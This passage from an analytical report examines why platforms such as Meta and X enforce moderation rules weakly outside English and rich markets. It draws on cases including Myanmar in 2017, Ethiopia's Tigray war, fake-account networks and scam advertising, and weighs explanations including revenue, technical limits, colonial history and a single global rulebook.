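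Meta dropped two other recommendations, citing more urgent work. One was to give users a more specific reason for each strike, which Meta says it already does in the vast majority of cases. The other was to measure hate speech by the group it targets, such as Jews or Muslims. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether Meta protects one group better than another.

### Censorship or error?

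Many affected users believe platforms silence them on purpose. Of the 83 Tamil speakers who gave a reason for losing a post, 55 said the platform wanted to silence their opinion, and only one said the platform did not understand their language. A joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions to censor" Palestinians and their supporters. Access Now, a digital rights group, said the review proved that the censorship was "fundamentally biased".

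In its review, BSR found "unintentional bias" at Meta, meaning policies that look neutral, or exist to comply with the law, but affect some people more than others. It found no evidence that Meta or its staff had set out to harm any group. That second finding is not conclusive, because Meta paid for the review and supplied much of the evidence. Still, the details fit error better than a plan. A contractor's mistake with a list caused the #AlAqsa block, and Meta also wrongly restricted Israeli accounts.

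These errors can look like censorship because they affect political posts most. Lists of banned groups contain the names and symbols of political movements, so software that misreads those names and symbols will remove posts about politics far more often than posts about other subjects. The lists are also political. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company built its list by combining those of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Enforcing such a list can restrict the speech of Palestinians or Tamils more than other people's even if Meta has no dislike of them, and better translation would not fix this.

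Platforms remove some posts because governments want them removed. Current and former platform staff told Bhatia and Elswah that companies often comply with requests from the authorities in India and Sri Lanka, with little notice to users. One former moderator in India said that criticism of the government is treated the same in English as in Tamil. If that is generally true, removals of such posts have little to do with language. Posting the same political messages in both languages from similar accounts would help test this, because mistakes caused by poor Tamil moderation should be rarer in English.

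Better figures on government requests would help even more. Governments can ask Meta to remove a legal post by reporting it as a breach of Meta's own rules, and Meta then records an ordinary violation. BSR recommended that Meta publish how many such requests it receives. Meta agreed in 2022, but in December 2025 it was still working out how to collect the numbers.

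## What harm has followed where enforcement was weak?

In Myanmar in 2017 and in Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022, Facebook left up calls for violence against a minority while soldiers and militias were killing its members. People in both countries had warned the company, which had few staff who could read the posts. This is well documented, but it is much harder to estimate how many deaths Facebook would have prevented by enforcing its rules properly.

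### Myanmar before and during 2017

The Rohingya are a Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by an armed Rohingya group, the army began what it called "clearance operations". Security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, burned down hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022).

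About 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012. Then two foreign phone companies entered the market, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) estimates that Facebook had about 18 million active users there in August 2017, in a population of 53 million. Many of them used no other site.

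Facebook was warned about Myanmar as early as 2013. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the documentary filmmaker Aela Callan told a Facebook vice president that November about hate speech and false reports during the previous year's riots. He put her in touch with the company's project for bringing the internet to poor countries and with two other officials, but she said none of them "could deal with the actual problem". In 2014 a researcher, Matt Schissler, told Facebook staff about a Burmese page whose title included a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims", and Facebook removed it. That July, a false rumour about the rape of a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. The government couldn't reach anyone at Facebook and briefly blocked the site. In 2015 Schissler and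 David Madden, the founder of the Yangon technology centre Phandeeyar, each gave a talk on the danger at Facebook's headquarters.

Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin. In 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million users, or one for every 1.8 million. Meta has never disclosed how many it had during the killings of 2017, and accounts differ for spring 2018. The journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang counted five Burmese speakers that April. Facebook told American legislators that it had added "dozens" over the previous two years, and in June Reuters found about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar at a contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), published on Facebook's behalf, reported 99 by November. That is roughly one for every 200,000 users, close to the ratio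 for Danish in 2025. Myanmar's army had been driving out a minority, so a ratio that may be tolerable in Denmark is a poor guide to what Myanmar needed.

Technical failures made the shortage of people worse. Facebook's interface, including the tool for reporting posts, was at first only in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Most also typed Burmese with Zawgyi, a font system that stores letters differently from Unicode, the international standard. The same word could reach Facebook's software as different strings of code, so a program looking for a slur in one form would miss it in the other. Facebook also mistranslated a post that called for killing everyone in Myanmar who was a "kalar", a slur for Muslims of South Asian descent. The English version read "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

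In May 2017, Facebook tried a cruder method, removing large numbers of posts that contained "kalar". The same letters occur in the Burmese words for chickpea and chair, so it removed harmless posts too. In the last quarter of that year, Facebook's own systems found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, and users reported the rest. By the third quarter of 2018, its systems found 63%, according to Warofka. Such a large change within a year suggests that lack of effort had limited detection more than any fundamental difficulty with the language had.

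Reporting a post seldom helped. Amnesty International interviewed six Rohingya refugees who had reported hateful posts before or during the 2017 killings. Facebook had either ignored their reports or told them the posts broke no rule. One, a community educator, said he had reported more than 100 posts since 2014 without result. In June 2017 a visiting Facebook employee told Victoire Rio, who then worked at Phandeeyar, that reviews took six hours on average. Her team tested this and found that Facebook took more than 48 hours to review most of the posts they reported, if it reviewed them at all.

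UN investigators also made four reports to Facebook about a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with them. Commenters were urging people to kill him. Facebook answered each report by saying that the post did not violate its standards. The post came down several weeks later, after the investigators found a contact inside the company. Months afterwards, they found at least 16 copies still circulating. The man received multiple death threats.

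### What the investigations of Myanmar concluded

The United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that the role of social media was "significant" and that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective". It did not find that posts had caused particular killings, but it called for an independent examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide country-level figures on hate speech. Time reported that the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further that March, describing social media's role as "determining", but the written report is the better guide to what the mission's evidence could support.

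Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, the consultancy that later examined its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) accepts that posts "have been linked to offline violence" but warns that Facebook's link to human rights violations in Myanmar "should not be overestimated". BSR worried that attention to the company would divert scrutiny from the government and the army. This was a judgement about responsibility, and BSR did not try to measure how much the posts contributed to the violence. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* explains that it chose "a distinctly forward-looking approach" and concentrated on recommendations. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), on the legal blog Opinio Juris, called the result "anodyne".

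Amnesty International judged Meta most harshly, concluding that it "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Amnesty mainly blamed the software that ranks and recommends posts. It argues that because Facebook earns more when people spend longer on the site, the company built systems that favour posts that provoke a reaction, which included posts expressing hatred of the Rohingya.

Facebook said in August 2018 that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate speech" in Myanmar, according to NDTV. That month it removed the accounts of senior officers, including the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and kept the data for investigators. In November it conceded that it hadn't been "doing enough", but stressed BSR's point that one company could not solve Myanmar's problems. When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its systems from amplifying hatred, the company declined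 to answer because of pending lawsuits, and said its investments since then had been significant.

Those investments have had some lasting effect. Between August 2025 and July 2026, a local group found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough that international law would allow or require restricting them. Over half targeted the Rohingya. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that 132 of the posts (57%) were gone within a month, before the group had complained about any. The group then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook removed three of these, and another 13 after appeals, which left 84 posts up (36% of the 232).

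Most of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most rejected appeals came back after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook closes some reports automatically when a deadline passes, but the group can't rule out batch processing by staff or software. It found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and tips, so 57% is not a removal rate for Burmese hate speech in general, and users may have deleted some of the posts themselves. The group also judged posts by international human rights standards, which don't exactly match Facebook's rules. But a user in Myanmar who reports a hateful post that has already been up for a month evidently has little more chance of success than the refugees had in 2017.

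### Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022

In November 2020, war broke out in northern Ethiopia between the federal government and the party that ran the Tigray region. Troops from neighbouring Eritrea and forces from Ethiopia's Amhara region fought on the government's side. According to internal documents that CNN reported on in October 2021, Facebook had placed Ethiopia in its highest tier of at-risk countries and judged its own measures there insufficient.

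Ethiopians speak more than 80 languages. Haugen said in October 2021 that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of the six main ones. The next month Meta announced that it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali, and had detection software for Amharic and Oromo. Both statements can be true if Haugen meant the software. But much of the incitement against Tigrayans was in Amharic, which Meta did cover. Poor enforcement in a language Meta claimed to support was therefore at least as serious a problem as the lack of coverage in others. Global Witness's test advertisements in Amharic also suggested this.

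The best-known killing is that of Meareg Amare Abrha, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook users posted his name and photograph and accused him of supporting the Tigrayan forces. On 3 November gunmen followed him home from the university and shot him outside his house. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had reported the posts before the attack, and that Facebook told him eight days after his father's death that it had removed one of them. By his account, another was still up in December 2022, when he sued Meta in Kenya.

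In February 2022, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported on other deaths, including that of Gebremichael Teweldmedhin, a Tigrayan jeweller in the city of Gondar. His relatives blamed a wider campaign of online hatred and calls for violence. His case is weaker evidence of Facebook's role than the professor's, because the posts in the professor's case singled him out.

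Meta also runs a special channel through which selected local organisations can report dangerous posts. A 2023 review by Internews, which supports independent media, found that partners in Ukraine could expect a response within 72 hours, while reports about the Tigray war in Ethiopia sometimes went unanswered for months. Both countries were at war, so the difference is hard to explain by the severity of the danger.

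Amnesty International's *‘A death sentence for my father’* (2023), whose title comes from the Meareg case, concluded that Meta had contributed to serious human rights abuses against Tigrayans. According to the Addis Standard, an Ethiopian newspaper, Amnesty found that Meta had done too little about dangerous posts despite repeated warnings from Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts. As in Myanmar, Amnesty blamed Meta's algorithms and business practices as well as its moderation.

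Meta said in November 2021 that it had acted on more than 92,000 posts for hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October, and had found 98% of them before any user reported them. That percentage, like Meta's other detection rates, leaves out posts the company missed. Meta also pointed out that fewer than one in ten Ethiopians used Facebook, which is a stronger point because it limits how many people the posts can have reached directly. After the Kenyan lawsuit, the company said that it employed people with local knowledge and was still improving detection in the main languages.

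### Did the posts cause the violence?

The long record of warnings proves that Facebook knew of the danger, which matters a great deal for blame, but it can't show what would have happened if the company had listened. Hateful posts and killings increased together, but that is little evidence of what would have happened either. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for trials, found thousands of hateful posts on pages with ties to the army between July and December 2017. Armies at war produce propaganda, so the decision to attack may have caused both the posts and the killings. Attacks also give people something to post about.

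Economists have avoided this problem elsewhere by using differences in exposure that are unrelated to local tensions. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts on a far-right party's Facebook page surged, attacks rose more in places with more Facebook users. That extra rise disappeared during internet and Facebook outages. Outages don't change local attitudes to refugees, so the pattern is hard to explain unless Facebook played some part.

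Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found something similar in Russia in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019). The social network VK spread first to cities that happened to have sent more students to its founder's university. Greater use of VK led to more hate crime in cities where nationalism was already strong and had no clear effect elsewhere. This suggests Myanmar was the sort of place where social media would do the most damage.

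An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina suggests that Facebook can also improve people's views of other ethnic groups. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues asked some users to deactivate their accounts in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those users ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than users who stayed on the site, chiefly if they lived among their own group and rarely met anyone else. Facebook had apparently given them some friendly contact that they lacked offline. The result may not apply to countries in conflict or where the army runs the most popular pages, since neither was true of Bosnia.

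All three studies estimate the effect of people using a platform more or less, rather than the effect of better enforcement. The closest evidence on enforcement also comes from Germany. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that after a 2017 law forced platforms to remove illegal hate speech quickly, attacks on refugees fell in towns with many far-right Facebook users relative to other towns. The effect was modest, but it shows that removing posts can prevent some violence, at least in a peaceful country with a working police force.

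Violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia did not depend on Facebook. Riots in Myanmar's Rakhine State killed at least 80 people in June 2012, when hardly anyone in the country was online, and clashes that year displaced 140,000. Soldiers under a single chain of command carried out most of the killings of 2017, and a few hundred more moderators probably would not have changed the generals' plans. In Ethiopia, the government cut off phone and internet connections in Tigray for much of the war. Some of the worst massacres happened there, including one in the town of Axum by troops from Eritrea, a country where few people have internet access. Facebook posts could have shaped opinion in the rest of Ethiopia, but they probably do not explain what Eritrean soldiers did.

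Myanmar's army and nationalist monks had also spread their propaganda for years through sermons, pamphlets, magazines and DVDs. Offline media can be deadly on their own. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a hate radio station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of participation in the 1994 genocide to the broadcasts. Rio thinks Facebook let propagandists in Myanmar reach more people, faster, with precise targeting and at almost no cost. She thinks it is difficult to tie the events of 2017 to individual posts, but that years of campaigning on Facebook helped create "an enabling environment". Her main evidence is that the public overwhelmingly supported the army's use of force, although offline propaganda would have had the same effect on opinion.

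If Facebook's ranking system pushed hateful posts to more people, better moderation would have solved only part of the problem. Irving made this objection in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), soon after Facebook removed the generals' accounts. Internal research gives it some support. Facebook staff wrote in 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, and a 2019 memo urged the company to stop giving harmful posts "unnatural distribution".

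After the Mandalay riots in Myanmar, Facebook released a set of digital stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could place under hateful posts. An activist who promoted the stickers told Amnesty that the ranking system counted each one as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people.

But the internal documents describe Facebook as a whole, and nobody outside the company has measured how much its ranking increased the reach of anti-Rohingya posts. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification in its recent study but gave up after months because platforms disclose too little. It did notice that platforms soon recommended discriminatory posts to new accounts that had searched for related material. Amnesty's claim about ranking is plausible, but it rests on less evidence from Myanmar than Amnesty's findings about moderators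 and ignored reports.

The case for a causal link is stronger where a post names a victim or sets off a crowd. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack and warned Muslims of the reverse. Local groups linked the messages to at least three violent incidents. Few steps separated the posts from the harm in the cases of the Mandalay rumour, the threats against the man accused of helping the UN, and the posts about Professor Meareg, and faster removal could have prevented it. But published accounts do not establish whether the professor's killers had seen the posts. The evidence suggests that Facebook made the army's campaigns as a whole easier to justify, but it is not enough to estimate how many deaths Facebook added.

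### Abuse of women in South Asia

Women in South Asia can face serious danger from posts that a moderator elsewhere would consider trivial. In November 2023, relatives shot dead an 18-year-old woman in the Kohistan region of Pakistan after a photograph of her with a man, which police said was doctored, spread on social media. A photograph of two clothed people standing together breaks no obvious rule on nudity or violence, so a reviewer would need to know that it could endanger her.

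The broadest research is by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, mostly at Google, who interviewed 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh for *"They Don't Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go"* (2019). About two thirds had experienced unwanted contact or stalking online, 15% had been impersonated, and 14% had had personal content leaked. The women mostly sought help from family and friends, and few turned to platforms or the police, so a company that relies on user reports will miss most of this abuse. The researchers did not choose the women at random, so the percentages don't apply to South Asian women in general.

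For public figures, two Amnesty projects allow a rough comparison between countries. During India's 2019 election, volunteers working with Amnesty's Indian branch labelled 114,716 tweets that mentioned 95 women politicians and found 13.8% of them "problematic" or "abusive". Muslim politicians received more abuse than Hindu ones. An earlier project, on women politicians and journalists in the United States and Britain, found 7.1%. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with Twitter, because the Indian tweets came from an election campaign and different volunteers labelled them. Both projects counted abuse that people had posted, and neither shows how much more of it Twitter removed in one country than in another. Although harm to women in the region is well documented, little evidence isolates how much weak enforcement contributed to it.

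### Fake accounts outside the priority countries

Facebook's failure to enforce its rules against networks of fake accounts is much better documented than the harm that followed. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at the company until September 2020, worked on the problem of fake likes and comments. In her spare time, she began looking for politicians who used them. She later gave internal records to The Guardian, which published them in April 2021.

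Zhang's first large case involved Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras. Over six weeks in 2018, his posts received likes from 59,100 accounts, of which 46,500 (79%) were fake. Many of the fake accounts were Facebook pages, which are intended for businesses and organisations, but these had personal names and photographs. An administrator of the president's official page ran hundreds of them. Zhang reported the network in August 2018, and Facebook took it down about 11 months later, in July 2019.

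In Azerbaijan, people linked to the ruling party used thousands of such pages to harass opposition politicians and independent news outlets, posting about 2.1 million comments in 90 days. Facebook took 14 months to act after Zhang found the pages. The Guardian found that Facebook acted much faster on cases in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland. When Zhang pressed for more action, a vice president told her that the company should start with "top countries" and work down. Facebook replied publicly that it "fundamentally" disagreed with her description of its priorities and that it had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts worldwide.

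Language explains little of this delay. Hondurans write in Spanish, for which Facebook has many moderators, and Zhang detected the networks from account records without reading the posts. In Myanmar, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar studied 43 pages, many of which posed as entertainment pages and mixed propaganda with celebrity gossip. The pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, and the same material sometimes appeared on several of them within minutes. Facebook could also have noticed these patterns without any Burmese speakers, but it removed the pages only in August 2018, a year after the killings began.

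The networks' effects are less certain. Fake likes make a politician look popular and may push his posts up other people's feeds, but nobody has shown that they altered an election in Honduras. The harm in Azerbaijan is easier to see, because readers who opened an opposition outlet's page found it full of hostile comments, which its journalists had to deal with.

### Scam advertising

Meta earns money directly from scam advertisements until it stops them. In November 2025 the journalist Jeff Horwitz reported, citing internal documents, that the company had projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta blocked an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10%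 estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a selective view.

One remedy for scam advertisements is to check every advertiser's identity before accepting their advertisements. In December 2025 Horwitz reported that Meta had estimated that worldwide checks would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue in lost business. Meta decided instead to check all advertisers mainly where a regulator insisted on it. Taiwan insisted, and scam advertisements there fell sharply. According to the documents behind the report, some of the advertisements that Meta blocked in Taiwan were shown to users in other countries instead.

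This is unusually good evidence that enforcement makes a difference, because Meta kept the same platform and software, changed one requirement in one place, and the number of scams dropped. The figures are Meta's own, and outsiders can't check how it counted. Stone said that identity checks were only one of several tools and that user reports of scams had fallen by about half in a year.

Countries differ here in regulation more than in language or wealth, and many rich countries had no such requirement either. Poorer countries are still likely to fare worst, because a government needs some leverage over Meta to impose one. Consistent with this, the removal audit of Twitter found that far more scam tweets survived in India, Kenya and Nigeria than in the United States. No platform publishes how much money its users lose to scams in each country, so the size of the harm remains unknown where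 victims can least afford the losses.

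## Why does the gap persist?

The most common explanation for weak enforcement is that companies put most of their effort into users who earn them money and countries whose governments can punish them. This would explain why Meta chose to check every advertiser mainly where a regulator insisted. Other explanations are technical obstacles, the legacy of colonial rule, and companies' use of one global set of rules for moderation. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which languages should fare worst.

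### Money and leverage

Advertisers pay far more to reach people in rich countries. Leung, in *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*, notes that the United States and Canada had only 9% of Facebook's users but that North America brought in 38% of Meta's revenue in 2024. A user there therefore brought in roughly six times as much revenue as the average user elsewhere. That average includes Western Europe, so the gap with Ethiopia or Myanmar is probably much wider. Leung adds that returns diminish as a company supports smaller languages, because advertising to a very small community is unlikely to repay the cost.

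A former Meta employee gave a similar account in *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), saying that the safety team "prioritized the US" because Western markets produced most of the revenue. Advertisers can also push a company to moderate more, as many did by leaving X after it cut its moderation staff, but they have little reason to do so in countries where they spend little.

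Governments can fine platforms for neglecting enforcement. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, although for breaking transparency rules rather than for leaving up harmful posts. A small, poor country has much less leverage over a company. It may also face pressure from the American government, since Meta's leaders pledged in January 2025 to work with the Trump administration against regulation abroad, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2025).

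If money and leverage are the main causes, the number of moderators should rise with revenue and the threat of fines, even among languages with plenty of data.

### Technical obstacles

Part of the technical explanation is that classifiers have too few labelled posts to learn from. Methods designed around English make this worse. For example, developers often reduce words to their roots before training a model. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that software can turn the word for "nipples", which is common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", so the classifier misses the harassment.

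Some of these obstacles come from the choice of method. A linguist who works on Quechua said that results improved significantly when her team split words according to Quechua grammar rather than how often letters occur together. Companies may not have to build everything themselves. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tech Policy Press that they could vet and use the datasets local organisations are already creating.

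If technical obstacles are the main cause, enforcement is likely to be good wherever data are plentiful, and companies are likely to hire extra moderators where their software is weakest.

### Colonial history and control of data

Shahid and colleagues accept that data are scarce but argue that colonial history and company policy helped cause the scarcity. They interviewed 22 specialists, most of whom worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Many blamed the companies for not sharing users' posts. One researcher said Kenyans spread ethnic hatred with the word "madoadoa" ("spots") around the 2007 election but had switched to phrases from a popular song by 2022. The researcher could not study the change without access to both old and recent posts.

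Platform data has become harder for researchers to get. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and specialists complained that TikTok gave researchers access only in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said that companies had become more protective of their data since ChatGPT came out, because they want it for their own language models.

Part of the argument is that colonial governments and churches suppressed local languages, which left less writing to digitise. Early software also handled non-Latin scripts badly, so many people learned to type in Latin letters and mix in European words. The Quechua researchers said companies still rely on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are a poor guide to how people insult each other today. The Quechua linguist said that when her group contacted Google, the company proposed that they work as volunteers.

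If this account is right, languages of formerly colonised peoples will do worse than European languages of similar size, and will continue to while companies control the data. The interviews are good evidence of what local researchers lack, but weaker evidence of why companies act as they do, because only four of the 22 interviewees worked in safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The researchers also chose colonialism as their framework for interpreting the interviews, so the interviews did not test it. Amharic fits the theory poorly. It is low-resource and Facebook moderated it badly, yet it was the language of an African empire that Italy occupied for only five years.

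### One rulebook for the world

The organisational explanation concerns how companies write and apply their rules. Meta titles one of its policy pages *The Community Standards apply the same to everyone, everywhere*. Company representatives told Elswah and colleagues that a single policy works for billions of posts, treats people who post about the same event alike wherever they live, and lets a company tell an authoritarian government that its rules are not open to local "edits". Moderators said that a single policy was easier to learn.

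People also disagree about what the words in a rule mean. When Facebook published its detailed guidelines in 2018, its head of policy, Monika Bickert, told reporters that people in different parts of the world often define terms such as "bullying" and "threat" very differently (Fortune, 2018). Detailed, shared definitions at least give moderators in Manila and Dublin the same starting point.

Rules based on American law and norms can miss local abuse. Former Quechua moderators said they left harmful posts up because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no rule they could cite. A policy lead at an American company described a "coverage model", in which staff considered tailoring enforcement to a language only during a crisis or when a government applied pressure. A change made for one country also reaches all the others, as happened with the January 2025 changes that Meta designed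 around American politics but applied worldwide.

The protection against governments is weaker than companies suggest. According to Meta's *Content Restrictions*, when a government reports a post as illegal, staff first check it against the global rules and remove it if it breaks them. If the post doesn't break those rules, Meta may still restrict it under local law.

Local rules can also be harmful. A moderator who reviewed Arabic videos for TikTok described having to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible, and the limit depended on the country. An Indian company banned criticism in Tamil of Periyar, a philosopher widely celebrated in South India, but allowed it in other Indian languages. Rules like these favour the majority's views over those of people who challenge them, including women and gay people. A distant company with a single rulebook may serve such users better,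 provided it enforces the rules.

Companies seem to prefer uniform decisions even where national laws differ. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms in Europe and found that over 99% applied across the whole European Union and its closest neighbours.

In the worst failures, posts calling for the killing of Rohingya or Tigrayans plainly broke Facebook's global rules, and the company needed more people who could read them. The rulebook itself may well account for some of the errors in Quechua. If it is the main problem overall, mistakes should be most common where local customs and insults differ most from American ones, even in languages with many moderators.

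### Languages with plenty of data

Technical obstacles do not easily explain the gap in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. All three languages have large amounts of digital text, and poor software would not explain why X had so few moderators for them. Tonneau and colleagues found that X had less than a tenth as many moderators per post for each of these languages as for English.

Colonial suppression of languages doesn't explain the Spanish and Portuguese figures either, since colonisers brought both languages to Latin America. Low revenue is a better explanation, because most speakers of each language live in middle-income countries. It fits Arabic less well, since many Arabic speakers live in the rich Gulf states.

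Meta also divides Spanish posts by market. According to Leung, posts from Spain get country-specific review, while Venezuela, Honduras and Nicaragua share a regional queue. Meta does not treat Cuba as a "separate market", so Cuban posts go into a general Spanish queue. In one case Meta removed a Cuban woman's protest speech as hate speech, and the Oversight Board ruled that it should have stayed up. Reviewers with more knowledge of Cuba might have recognised the speech as a call to political action.

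Some failures involve work that requires little technology, such as translating warning labels. Leung describes a study in which researchers shared the same English misinformation on four platforms, with the interface set to each of nine widely used languages. TikTok translated its warning labels into all nine. Facebook translated them only partly into Spanish, Russian and Bengali, and X left some in English. YouTube hid the labels it had not translated, so users saw no warning. Translating a standard label into Spanish is cheap and easy, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse. TikTok's better result fits its commercial aim of building a strong user base in the Global South.

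A second study that Leung describes looked at more than 100 pieces of coronavirus misinformation on Facebook. Among claims that fact-checkers had already identified as false, 29% of those in English had no warning label, compared with 68% in Italian and 70% in Spanish. The sample covered six languages, so the percentages are rough. Italy is a rich country and Italian has plenty of data, so neither poverty nor a lack of data explains the Italian result well. It seems more likely that Facebook built its systems for English first.

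### Small languages in rich countries

YouTube staffs European languages relatively generously. This fits the money explanation, since European users are valuable and EU law is a credible threat, but it also fits the colonial explanation, because these are European languages.

X's staffing is harder to explain. It had proportionally more moderators for Bulgarian than for English, but only one person proficient in Dutch, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). The report also listed 81 German speakers and 52 French speakers. The Netherlands is much richer than Bulgaria, and the same EU law applies in both countries.

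The gap may persist partly because of where outsourcing firms have offices. According to Elswah and colleagues, firms in Nairobi hired mostly Kenyans to review Kiswahili content, mainly to avoid visa problems. X had Tagalog moderators although it did not offer its interface in Tagalog. The language is spoken in the Philippines, a major outsourcing centre. If X counts whatever languages its contractors speak, some of its staffing figures reflect hiring convenience more than a decision about which users matter.

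Regulators can draw attention to even a very small language, as they did with Irish. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that, after riots in Dublin in November 2023, the European Commission told platforms that their lack of Irish-language moderators was "a point of vulnerability". Meta no longer had Irish-language reviewers by 2025, so any effect the pressure had on the company did not last.

Germany is a better test of whether the threat of fines works, because its 2017 law on illegal hate speech allowed fines of up to €50 million. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate in German would have cost Twitter about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine. Yet Twitter removed no more hate in German than in languages not covered by such a law. The researchers suggest this was because German authorities had fined companies for reporting and procedural failures,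 not for leaving hate speech up.

An older study, *A feast for trolls* (2021), suggests the opposite. Volunteers reported toxic posts in several languages, and platforms removed the highest share in German. The researchers credited the German law, which required companies to act on reported posts within 24 hours. The two results are compatible if the law made platforms answer complaints faster but did little to make them look for unreported hate.

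### Reluctance in every language

Twitter left most hateful tweets up in English too, both in the removal audit and in an earlier study, which found that only 3.6% of hateful tweets from 2020 were gone after one month. English had the most data and a large moderation team, and Twitter wrote its rules in it, so none of the explanations for neglecting particular languages can account for the hate left up in English.

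Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hateful posts stay up because of how companies allocate resources, not because of technical limits. One possible motive is that divisive posts attract attention, which platforms sell to advertisers. Among the more popular hateful tweets in the audit, those with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

In the eight languages the audit covered, Twitter's general reluctance to remove hate mattered more than any difference between languages. If Twitter had removed hate in all eight at the English rate, it would have taken down only five or six more of every hundred hateful tweets. The same may not be true of Amharic or Burmese, which the audit did not cover.

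Technical limits still matter because poor classifiers make moderation more expensive. In the researchers' simulation, Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to achieve a similar result, though the number of posts accounted for part of the difference. A company that cared only about profit would therefore give up on moderation sooner in Arabic, even if Arabic and German speakers were equally valuable to advertisers.

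### Where the causes are tangled

Facebook's failure to enforce its rules in Burmese in 2017 fits every explanation. Myanmar produced little revenue, Facebook's software had trouble processing Burmese text, Britain had once ruled the country, and the company wrote its rules in English. Because all four factors were present, the case can't show which mattered most.

Within about a year, Facebook had expanded its review team for Myanmar, and its software was finding most of the hate speech the company removed there. Myanmar was still not a rich market, and neither its colonial past nor Facebook's global rulebook had changed. The main change was intense international criticism, a level of attention few countries ever get. The improvement under that pressure suggests that the other obstacles had been easier to overcome than Facebook's earlier record implied.

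Published data rarely allow a cleaner comparison because platforms report staffing mainly for EU languages, where high revenue, strong regulators and a European history usually go together. These reports began with the Digital Services Act, so they can't show how companies staffed those languages before it. The act's reporting rules also require accuracy figures for automated moderation in each language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that many platforms had not provided them, and X gave figures for only seven languages.

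The causes also reinforce one another. A company that expects little revenue from a language hires few moderators for it, so it collects few labelled posts and ends up with a poor classifier. The company then has another reason not to pay for good moderation.

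## Does replacing moderators with AI and user-written notes narrow the gap?

Large language models could break this cycle. A company can use one to read posts in Hausa or Sinhala without recruiting anyone, and each extra language costs little. It can also add computing power much faster than it can hire when a crisis causes a surge in posts, as in May 2021, when Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers. Meta (2026) made this case in March, when it announced systems that can "increase capacity in any language based on need" and recognize regional slang and code words.

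In many languages, the human moderation that AI would replace is poor. Meta's reviewers handled Igbo posts through machine translation. In Sri Lanka, where anti-Muslim riots reportedly killed three people in 2018, Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala, the majority language. That phrase comes from a consultancy that Meta hired to investigate, and it is quoted in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, an international network of digital rights groups. Even a model with a mediocre grasp of Sinhala could probably find more incitement than two people can. AI might therefore help most in the languages that companies had neglected most, provided it understands them well enough. However, some public guard models did little better than guessing on difficult Arabic sentences.

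### What Meta's figures cover

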